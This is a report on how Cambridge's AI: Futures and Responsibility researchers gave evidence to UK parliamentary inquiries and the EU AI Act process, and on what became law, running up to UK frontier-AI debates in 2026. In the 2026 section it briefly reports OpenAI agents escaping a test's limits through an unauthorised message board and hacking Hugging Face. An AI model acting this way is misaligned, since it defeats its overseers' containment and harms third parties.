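# The policy work of Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme: evidence to the UK Parliament, the EU AI Act and the AI safety summits

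## The Cambridge programme and its first evidence to Parliament, 2017 to 2021

AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) is a research programme at the University of Cambridge that studies the long-term effects of artificial intelligence and advises governments on how to handle them. Two Cambridge centres run it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on dangers that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, including nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change as well as AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) concentrates on AI and its place in society. Researchers developed the proposal for LCFI at CSER and at CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, according to CSER's funding announcement, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

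On its website, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) divides its work into understanding how AI might have lasting or extreme effects, finding ways to steer those effects, and getting the resulting policies adopted. Its exact starting date is unclear, but it was running by November 2020, judging by the dated screenshots in its *Research themes*. The first evidence to Parliament, from October 2017, therefore probably came before the programme existed, and the two UK submissions of 2021 carry CSER's name. Their connection to AI:FAR is the people who wrote them.

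Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists Henry Shevlin and John Burden as co-directors. Jess Whittlestone, a former deputy director, now heads AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

The Singapore Conference on AI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH*, a speaker profile from April 2025, wrongly lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as "Director" of CSER in its heading, though its text lists him as director of AI:FAR. He was CSER's founding executive director and its acting director from 2021 to 2023, and is now a research affiliate there, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He is also an associate director at LCFI. Matthew Connelly took over as CSER's director in July 2023, and S. M. Amadae has held the post since March 2025, as the Institute for Technology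 and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* records. According to the European Commission, the members of the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, though panel members serve in a personal capacity.

### What happens to a submission

A select committee is a group of members of one or both Houses of Parliament that investigates a subject and makes recommendations. It publishes a list of questions, and anyone may answer in writing. Staff and specialist advisers read the answers, members pick a few people to question in person, and the committee normally publishes the written evidence. The government replies to the final report, usually within a couple of months, but does not have to accept any of the recommendations.

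In a government consultation, a department asks for views on its own plan. Respondents are closer to the decision because the civil servants working on that plan read the replies. Those civil servants also choose the questions, some of which may be multiple choice, and often have a preferred answer by then.

The EU has a similar process for draft laws. After the European Commission adopts a proposal, it invites feedback for at least eight weeks, publishes the responses, and sends a summary to the European Parliament and the Council of member states, which can then amend the text. CSER and LCFI researchers gave feedback on the proposed AI Act this way in 2021.

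When a committee quotes a submission, it shows that somebody read it and found it useful, but not that the submission changed a decision. Showing that would require evidence that the committee recommended something it would not have recommended otherwise, and that the government accepted the recommendation and acted on it. Committees also worry about whether the government will follow through on their recommendations. The Lords AI committee made a large number of recommendations in 2018, and Holmes, one of its members, recalled that a follow-up report in 2020 included a warning against complacency and several more recommendations.

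### Catastrophic risk before the Lords

That committee, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, gave the Cambridge researchers their first major opportunity to advise Parliament. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) began with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should consider who receives them as well as how large they are. The second part answered the committee's question about ethical implications by discussing the potential for future advances to pose catastrophic risk. The third part argued that government intervention might reduce the risks but might also make them worse. Simon Beard worked at CSER and had help from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield there, from Martina Kunz at LCFI and from Andrew Ware at the University of New Hampshire. LCFI sent separate evidence, written mainly by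 its then executive director, Stephen Cave.

The committee also heard the opposite case. Wallace (2017), in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, wrote for the Center for Data Innovation that there was little or no evidence for fears of mass job destruction, loss of privacy or human extinction. He argued instead for protecting the supply of data, because he believed the long-term benefits of AI depended on it.

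At least one member was closer to Wallace's view on the most extreme risks. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told the Lords that killer robots and artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human abilities) had kept him awake when he first took up the subject, but that those risks were "a generation away and probably more". Beard's summary gives no date for a catastrophe, so the two positions don't strictly conflict, but a committee that thinks such risks are thirty years away will tend to focus its recommendations on other issues.

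In January 2021 a different Lords committee, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, took evidence on how well the UK prepares for dangers of every kind. It was a friendlier audience, with members including Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee. Beard and Cave appeared on 13 January alongside a Rolls-Royce director and a *Financial Times* editor, and the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) shows them attacking how the government listed its risks.

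Cave complained that the national risk assessment treated digital technology as two separate items, cyberattacks and disinformation. He asked the peers to imagine a committee studying the steam engine two hundred years earlier. It might have written rules against exploding boilers and missed industrialised warfare, rapid urbanisation and a new working class. He proposed starting with a few bad outcomes, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI and other causes made each more likely. Beard added that the assessment looked only at the immediate future and gave a lot of attention to attacks but very little to systemic risks. It was also classified, he said, so outside experts could not review it.

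Two weeks later CSER sent written evidence that offered a replacement method. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, first defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause significant loss of life or value across the world. The research literature has no agreed threshold, with some works putting it at 10% of the human population and others at 10 million deaths. The evidence defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential, and uses "extreme risk" to cover both.

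The higher threshold, 10% of humanity, is about 800 million people, eighty times the lower one. Avin and colleagues put the Covid-19 death toll at the time at just over 2 million, or 0.025% of humanity, which was below both thresholds. They used this to argue that a much worse pandemic was possible, and added that few people outside the field had taken the risk of even this one seriously before 2020.

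They then proposed breaking any extreme risk into three parts:

1. the critical system whose safety limits a threat breaches, meaning a system that humanity needs in order to survive in its current form;
2. the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world;
3. the way in which people fail to prevent or contain it.

The scheme, from a 2018 paper by Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lord Rees and others, classifies catastrophic risks by the critical system they damage, how the harm spreads, and why people fail to stop it. In a pandemic, the disease attacks a vital part of the body, spreads through transport networks and human contact, and becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it quickly. For climate change, the critical system is agriculture, the weather system spreads the harm, and conflicting interests keep it going. Lord Rees was a member of the committee and already knew the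 scheme.

Avin and colleagues did not work through an AI case, so the following hypothetical example does not come from their evidence. Suppose that electricity grid operators in thirty countries buy the same AI system to balance supply and demand, and that during an unusual cold spell it wrongly disconnects power stations. The critical system is the electricity supply, on which water, hospitals and food distribution depend. The damage spreads through the shared software, because every operator's copy has the same fault and a single update or weather pattern can trigger it in many places. Prevention failed earlier, when no outside body tested the system in rare conditions, operators laid off the engineers who could run a grid by hand, and the first company to have a near miss did not disclose it.

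Each part points to a different remedy. Trained staff and manual controls protect the grid, a mix of suppliers slows the spread, and compulsory reports address the failure to disclose incidents. A blackout of a few hours would fall far below both thresholds. The case becomes extreme only if power stays off for weeks across many countries, and the three-part analysis can't be used to estimate how likely that is. This is its main weakness as a planning tool. It is good for finding places to intervene, but without that estimate a finance ministry can't use it to choose between spending on AI and spending on pandemics.

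The recommendations on AI were broad, and most lacked the budgets or named bodies that a department would need to act on them. Avin and colleagues wanted the UK to take an early lead on arms control for military AI, including multilateral prohibitions, especially on AI linked to nuclear forces. They asked for risk assessment at the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology, and for accountability throughout the life of high-technology systems, above all military ones. They said regulation, auditing and support for academic research would help outsiders hold developers to account. They also thought AI could be useful in emergencies if ethical review could keep pace. They saw a limited time in which to set international norms for AI, and advised the UK to weigh the merits of a single central institution against the risk that it would prove brittle.

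### The resilience submission

Eight months later, some of the same people produced a much more specific list. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) responded on 27 September 2021 to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on a new National Resilience Strategy. The eight signatories, including Whittlestone, Belfield and Ó héigeartaigh, wrote on CSER's behalf but noted that not everyone at the centre necessarily agreed.

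Their sharpest disagreement with the government was over whether to plan for existential risks at all. The Cabinet Office had suggested that planning for "statistically unlikely" ones might not be practicable. Maas and colleagues answered that a small yearly chance adds up. They cited models in which the annual probability of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17%, which gives a child born today a nearly 60% chance of living through one. The arithmetic holds for a life of about 78 years, if the yearly risk stays constant:

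1 − (1 − 0.0117)^78 ≈ 0.60

That is a good reply to the claim that a low annual probability justifies doing nothing. It applies to AI only if somebody can estimate the annual probability of an AI catastrophe, and Maas and colleagues did not estimate it.

They asked instead for the state to measure AI itself, because governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which they considered too slow and piecemeal. The state would track research progress through publications and benchmarks, judge how mature particular capabilities were, and keep testing deployed systems for harm. The proposal came from a 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. National government would be responsible for the work and keep the core datasets, even if it paid universities or companies to do some of it. Without this, they predicted, companies would exploit the government's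 lack of information, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and industry would end up funding measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

Measurement would also support checks on developers. Maas and colleagues recommended outside audits, red-team exercises (testers attacking a system to find its faults), rewards for people who report safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents. For power, water and similar infrastructure, much of it privately owned, they favoured standards set in law. They wanted particular scrutiny of systems that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. They also cautioned that automatic fail-safes can cause accidents by encouraging operators to trust the machine too much.

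On defence, they asked the UK to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications and to press other states to do the same. They also objected to the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that it required intelligence so close to human level that it was almost meaningless for any weapon likely to exist.

Two of the requests included annual costs, £1.5 million for a scheme to bring technical AI experts into government and £35 million for free computing power for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses. Both figures and several of the defence proposals came from *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. If the government had adopted any of these proposals, it would have been hard to tell how much credit belonged to the evidence and how much to the report.

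Maas and colleagues praised the National AI Strategy, in which the government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This commitment was a notable change from the view Croft had expressed in the Lords. But their submission can't have caused it, because the strategy came out on 22 September, five days before they submitted. Previous conversations with officials might have, but these rarely leave a public record.

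### Cambridge's own account of its influence

The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* says LCFI's "research and lobbying activities" led governments and companies worldwide to introduce measures on AI. It does not credit AI:FAR by name. Its most specific claim is that LCFI's research led the UK government to include AI governance in the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body. It also lists contributions to the report of the parliamentary select committee on AI and to US and EU strategies, and an invitation to lead one of four tracks at the UN's AI for Good Summit.

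The only supporting evidence is a quotation from Cora Govett, a deputy director at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. She said that LCFI, and Cave especially, gave her team "critical help" in establishing the need for the new body, and that Cave "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Govett was in a position to know, so her statement is decent evidence of influence on that body, but it is not evidence of influence on the American or European strategies. LCFI did send evidence to the select committee in 2017, so "contributed" is fair, but the university identifies no recommendation that the committee made as a result.

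## Evidence on AI governance and large language models in the UK since 2022

Cambridge's 2021 evidence covered AI as one danger among several. On 20 October 2022, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, later renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, opened an inquiry into AI alone. It asked how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and what respondents thought of the government's proposals. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks later. The committee eventually published more than 100 written submissions.

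### The Commons inquiry into AI governance

Two of those submissions involved people from AI:FAR, past or present. Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Giulio Corsi, all at Cambridge, wrote one with José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gives the Cambridge authors' affiliations as LCFI and CSER in its list of evidence, which does not mention AI:FAR.

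The committee quoted this submission near the start of its report to explain that developers were turning to "large, costly, wide-capability foundation models or general purpose AI systems" and then adapting them to particular tasks. The definition is a modest contribution, but it matters for regulation because if one model is used in products in twenty industries, somebody has to decide whether the rules apply to the model, the products or both. The committee did not question any of the submission's five authors in person before the interim report. Of the 24 witnesses it had heard by then, only Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on AI in medicine, was from Cambridge.

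The other submission came from Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, a PhD student at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge. Neither represented AI:FAR. Whittlestone had worked on the 2021 evidence about extreme risk by Avin and colleagues, but had since left for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), and Moulange's unit is not one of the two centres that run the programme. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, they made three recommendations:

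1. support the regulators with a wider set of institutions that can supply expertise and find and fill gaps in the rules;
2. consider more cross-sector, anticipatory regulation for extreme risks, especially as AI becomes more capable;
3. work with other countries on the risks they share.

The first recommendation responds to a weakness in the government's plan to let each existing regulator handle AI in its own field. Whittlestone had already described the problem in *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, a reply to the policy paper that preceded the White Paper. She wrote that some harms fall outside every regulator's remit, and gave the example of AI applied to dual-use scientific research, which can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Regulators would also face similar questions without a good way to share answers, and many would lack the expertise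 to keep up with increasingly general systems. She did not think a single new body had to solve these problems, and suggested that several bodies with different powers might work better. That would draw on more expertise, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for the most capable models.

The case for the second recommendation is mostly about timing. A medical regulator sees an AI model when somebody wants to use it in medicine, but if the model acquired a dangerous ability during training, such as helping people make a pathogen, the danger exists before the model reaches any sector. Whittlestone later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on managing these risks in advance, which is listed on GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone*.

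In its interim report of August 2023, the committee went further than Whittlestone and Moulange on legislation but less far on extreme risk. It wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws. Much of its argument was that if the UK was slow, EU or US rules might become the default even if they were worse. The MPs were sceptical about extreme risk. They placed the "existential challenge" last of twelve challenges, doubted that anyone could enforce a pause in development, and warned against viewing AI as something that creates machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions".

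The government replied in November 2023. It agreed to analyse whether regulators needed new powers, as the committee had recommended, but kept its existing approach and did not introduce a bill. That analysis is the government commitment closest to what the Whittlestone submission asked for, but the committee received more than 100 submissions, and others may well have asked for the same thing.

In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee softened its position on legislation, saying the next government should "be ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient. It was firmer about resources, calling the £10 million announced for regulators "clearly insufficient", and it wanted a central steering committee with the power to direct regulators where their remits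 overlapped. Both points fit the first Whittlestone recommendation. On the third recommendation, the MPs saw benefits in international cooperation but thought a global regime might be neither realistic nor desirable. They also said that existential risk deserved some attention, but that most regulation should deal with present harms.

### The AI White Paper

The government had published its own plan on 29 March 2023, during the Commons inquiry. The White Paper, *AI regulation: A pro-innovation approach*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles would not have legal force at first. A central function would coordinate the regulators and monitor risks across the economy.

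According to CSER, the White Paper cited two pieces of research with Cambridge connections. One was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 26 authors, including Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Beard. The other was a paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark arguing that governments should monitor AI development. Maas and colleagues had also relied on that paper in their resilience submission, and Whittlestone had asked for the same kind of monitoring in her reply to the earlier policy paper.

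Ó hÉigeartaigh commented on the White Paper as director of AI:FAR. He thought the sector-by-sector approach made sense for most uses of AI, but that foundation models were different because they would affect many sectors at once and each generation had shown surprising new abilities, some open to misuse. He wanted the central function to keep monitoring and evaluating them. He was also pleased that the government was considering monitoring the computing power used for training and requiring developers to report models above a certain size.

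Training compute is the total number of calculations a computer performs while building a model. For a large language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^24 calculations. The developer chooses both figures before it starts, so a government could require notice of a large training run before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

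Training compute is much less reliable as a guide to danger. Better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one, so a fixed compute threshold will gradually miss more of the models that could be dangerous. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but somebody still has to test them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's request for evaluation was therefore at least as important as the reporting rule.

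He also welcomed the promise that the central function would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI's effects on biosecurity. This promise was closer to the view of Maas and colleagues than to the Cabinet Office's 2021 position.

Several LCFI researchers commented alongside him and were more critical. More than a year before the Commons committee complained about the £10 million, Harry Law, a student fellow, said that relying on existing regulators would work only if they received enough money and technical training. Kerry McInerney said her team's 2022 study had found that companies frequently misadvertised AI video tools for recruitment. Eleanor Drage said that she, McInerney and Stephen Cave wanted the Office for AI, the government unit then in charge of the policy, to make companies state their products' limitations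 and back their marketing claims with proper research.

All of these were public comments. It is unclear whether AI:FAR also sent a formal reply to the consultation, which closed the following June. Belfield co-wrote a response with Labour for the Long Term, a group interested in long-term policy within the Labour movement, so that response was not the programme's.

### The Lords inquiry into large language models

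In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. None of AI:FAR, LCFI or CSER appears on its witness list. It is unclear whether any individual member of the programme submitted written evidence, so there is no basis for crediting the programme with any of the committee's recommendations.

The peers looked closely at whether the White Paper's design could work. The correspondence on UK Parliament's *Large language models* shows that the chair wrote to ten regulators on 14 September 2023, including those for broadcasting, data protection, medicines and school exams. The committee's report of 2 February 2024 included the heading "Where are the central functions?" Ó hÉigeartaigh had welcomed these functions ten months earlier. The peers wanted the government to staff its central teams faster and to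 give some regulators powers to investigate and impose penalties, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. They also asked for a legal review of who is liable when AI causes harm.

Two of the committee's other conclusions seem to conflict. It called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, but also argued that the government's narrow focus on safety could leave Britain behind in AI (House of Lords, 2024). Tech Monitor reported that the second claim surprised people in the industry because they thought of the government as fairly hands-off.

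The two are compatible if the tests apply only to a few very powerful models. A start-up building a tool for solicitors, for example, would then face no new test. The peers also wanted accredited standards and common auditing methods, which they said would help businesses and regulators. Their complaint about safety was partly about priorities, and one can share it and still think that a handful of models need compulsory checks.

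The government replied on 2 May 2024 and did not make the tests compulsory. It continued to rely on the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body set up in 2023, and on developers voluntarily letting the institute examine their models before release. Later that month the Commons committee said it was a major concern if, as reported, the institute was struggling to get that access. The Lords' mandatory tests would have addressed this weakness.

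### Frontier AI legislation in 2026

Labour won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the UK still has no law dedicated to these models. AI:FAR is not known to have given evidence to the parliamentary inquiries of 2025 and 2026, though it may have done so.

Parliament's interest in the subject grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Three years earlier, the Commons science committee had doubted that AI could make independent decisions. On 4 September, its new chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what rules existed for reporting such incidents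 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The government did not settle on an answer that autumn. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, ministers could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

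On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced several practical measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, was evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the developers and the US government to keep its early access. The government would extend two pilot schemes that had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws across 18 government departments. It was also planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, would report to the prime minister.

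Narayan's most significant proposal concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the protection of essential services and was already in the House of Lords. Ministers were considering amendments on reporting near misses, learning from AI incidents and the risk of losing control of AI systems. In 2021, Maas and colleagues had asked for developers to share incident information. Within about two weeks of Narayan's proposal, the government had tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If the clause becomes law in that form, it would provide much of the compulsory access that the institute lacks.

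A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of such access among ten gaps. Byrne's committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it was not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to a model before release, or action if the institute and a company disagreed about the model's safety. The MPs also found no mandatory reporting of incidents, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to halt a dangerous deployment. They recommended targeted laws and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which went well beyond what the science committee had asked for in 2024.

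The committee also opened a call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The call gives the Cambridge researchers another chance to submit evidence, on a subject close to Whittlestone and Moulange's third recommendation.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It is unclear how Reynolds's position fits with the October clause, which would let the government test models without necessarily requiring a test for every one.

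A developer that withdrew its products from Britain would lose customers, so it has some reason to accept British rules. But it would lose very little by refusing the AI Security Institute early access to a model, and Constantin notes that officials fear a new regulator could lead developers to refuse. Parliament could make early testing a condition of sale. That might work if developers value the British market enough, but most of the leading ones are American or Chinese, and Britain would be a small part of their business.

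## The 2021 submission on the EU AI Act and what became law

The EU began drafting a binding AI law well before the UK considered one. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published on 21 April, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few uses and leave most alone. Most of the rules applied to high-risk systems, whose developers would have to manage the risks, document how the system worked and provide for human oversight. A system counted as high-risk if it was one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use was listed in Annex III.

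In August 2021, six researchers from LCFI, CSER and the Universitat Politècnica de València responded to the Commission's invitation for feedback. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), Sam Clarke, Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas, Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the draft overall and asked for about a dozen changes. The submission doesn't mention AI:FAR. Most of the group had already advised the Commission on its AI White Paper, in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020).

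Their two main worries were that the law would fail to keep up with new AI capabilities and that AI would cause societal harm. Societal harm meant damage to institutions, markets or public information that may be slight for any one person. Their example was fake content that lowers trust in science without hurting any particular reader.

### Adding to the high-risk list

Annex III covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contained specific uses. Article 7 let the Commission add more by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law under powers the law itself gives. A new use had to meet both of these conditions:

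1. it fell within one of the eight areas;
2. it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the systems already listed.

Clarke and colleagues wanted to delete the first condition so that the Commission could add uses in any field. They also wanted the Commission to be able to list systems that posed a substantial risk of societal harm.

They illustrated this with a personal digital assistant that gives people legal, financial or medical advice. Such an assistant could wrongly tell thousands of tenants that they can stop paying rent. The Commission could not have listed it, however much harm it did, because the justice area covered AI that helps judges, not tenants. Under the Cambridge version, the decision would have depended only on the comparison of risks.

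Medical advice is a less clear example than the 2021 submission suggested. Software sold for diagnosis can count as a medical device, and the draft already allowed such products to be treated as high-risk. The gap was for general assistants that people ask about their symptoms, even though nobody markets them for medical use.

Their other version of the assistant promotes certain products or ideologies above others. Each user loses very little, perhaps by buying a slightly worse kettle, so it is hard to show a risk to anyone's health, safety or rights. Across millions of users, the same bias could shift a market or an election. This is the best argument for a separate test of societal harm, but their suggested wording probably would not have created one. They proposed reading Article 7(2)(d), on the extent of a harm, more broadly. That paragraph only helped the Commission measure the harms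 named in the second condition, so the condition also needed rewriting.

The European Parliament later took up much of the idea. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments adopted by the European Parliament (2023) would have let the Commission add whole areas and counted risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of member states wanted to keep the areas fixed, and its position prevailed. The final text keeps both of the original conditions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* shows.

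Cambridge can't take much credit for Parliament's position, because others had asked for similar things. EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, called for a "future proof" law a week before the Cambridge feedback appeared. That November, more than 100 civil society organisations jointly objected that the eight headings could not be changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) also asked the EU to take account of future risks.

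The final Act covers part of the assistant example. Annex III now includes AI intended to influence an election or how people vote, so an assistant built to win votes for a party is high-risk, but one that favours a party by accident because of its training data is not. Annex III still does not include legal advice for tenants.

### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model

Clarke and colleagues also saw a problem with how the draft handled general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. If a company fine-tuned a general language model to make legal or medical decisions, the draft left it unclear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the high-risk requirements.

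Neither company could easily do it alone. The developer knows what data it trained the model on but may not know that a court is using the model. The company selling to the court knows about that use but can't inspect the training data. If the law makes only the seller responsible, the seller may have to vouch for things it can't check. If only the developer is responsible, it has to prepare for every use a customer might invent.

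The Council of the European Union first proposed putting the burden on whoever gave a general-purpose system a regulated purpose. Its compromise text of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), treated that party as the provider. Offering a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, criticised the Commission's approach for treating AI like a finished product, when it passes between many parties.

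The final Act divides obligations between the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and has to meet the high-risk requirements. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

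The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council added these rules on models. The Cambridge group deserves credit for raising the problem fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, but almost everyone in AI policy was talking about it by the time the negotiators settled it.

A 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI made the original supplier's duties more specific. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the supplier must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, and can be fined for failing to do so. A supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which many could do with a sentence in their terms of service. A separate paragraph, which has no such exemption, requires anyone who supplies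 a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on information and access.

### The other requests

The table compares the submission's main requests with the final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, including the 2026 changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the full text with those changes marked.

| Request in 2021 | What the Act provides | Outcome |
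|---|---|---|
| Allow high-risk uses outside the eight areas | Article 7 limits additions to the listed areas | Not adopted |
| Allow listing for societal harm | Article 7 covers health, safety and fundamental rights only | Not adopted |
| Settle who is responsible for general-purpose systems | Articles 25, 53 and 55 divide the duties | Adopted |
| Stop companies understating AI's role in decisions | Article 6(3) exempts systems with little influence; Article 80 allows fines for abusing this | Partly adopted |
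| Let the AI Board propose changes to the annexes | Article 66 lets it recommend changes to Annex III and the list of bans | Adopted |
| Schedule reviews | Article 112 sets yearly and four-yearly reviews | Adopted |
| Make developers assess societal harm | Article 9 does not require it; Article 55 does for models with systemic risk | Partly adopted |
| Protect specifications from industry capture | Articles 40, 41 and 67 provide for balanced consultation | Partly adopted |
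| Name red-teaming and similar safeguards | Article 15 does not; Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Partly adopted |
| Open more channels for complaints | Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority; Article 87 protects whistleblowers | Adopted |
| Put monitoring experts on the AI Board | Article 65 reserves it for member states; Article 68 creates a separate scientific panel | Partly adopted |
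| Keep a European incident database | Article 73 requires reports but no shared database | Not adopted |
| Make Annex VIII updatable | Article 97 gives no power to amend it | Not adopted |

Some of the "adopted" results are less significant than they seem. The Commission's draft already included a yearly check of Annex III, which partly met the request for scheduled reviews. The final Act added one useful review, in which the Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas. Only Parliament and the Council can then add them.

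The change to the complaint channels is clearer. Under the draft, users were to report problems to the company that supplied the system. Clarke and colleagues wanted users, unions, NGOs, competitors and whistleblowers to be able to go to the authorities, and Article 85 is broad enough to cover all of them. But Edwards had also complained that people affected by AI had almost no role in the draft, and AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act* asked for stronger enforcement.

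The Act arguably worsened the problem of companies understating AI's role. Clarke and colleagues worried that a company might use AI to find a pattern, destroy the model and let its staff apply the pattern as if it were their own judgement. Article 6(3) now exempts a system listed in Annex III if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The company makes that assessment itself, and must document its reasons and register the system. Authorities can fine it for deliberate misclassification, but only if they detect it. The Omnibus then removed the summary of the company's reasons from the public register. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the aim was to make registration simpler and more proportionate, and national authorities can still ask for the full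 assessment.

The Annex VIII request also concerned the EU's public database of AI systems. The annex lists what companies must enter in the database, and the draft gave the Commission no way to update that list. Clarke and colleagues thought this was an oversight and wrote a clause to allow updates. They suggested that the database might one day need each system's parameter count and a measure of the computing power used to build it. The EU never added the clause. It does collect both figures for general-purpose models, but in technical documentation that developers give regulators on request, so outside researchers can't look them up in the database.

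Industry capture was a worry because companies can show that they comply by following agreed technical specifications, which gives them a reason to influence how these are written. The submission imagined a digital health adviser that is less accurate for one group of people. Suppose it is right 96% of the time for nine users in ten, and 86% of the time for the rest:

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%

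If the specification requires only 95% accuracy overall, the product passes. The company therefore has an incentive to argue for that measure over one that checks each group separately. Clarke and colleagues wanted the AI Board to be involved and civil society groups to be able to attend meetings and submit proposals. The Act requires the Commission to consult a forum that includes industry, academia and civil society when it drafts common specifications, so critics can object to a draft but have no vote on it.

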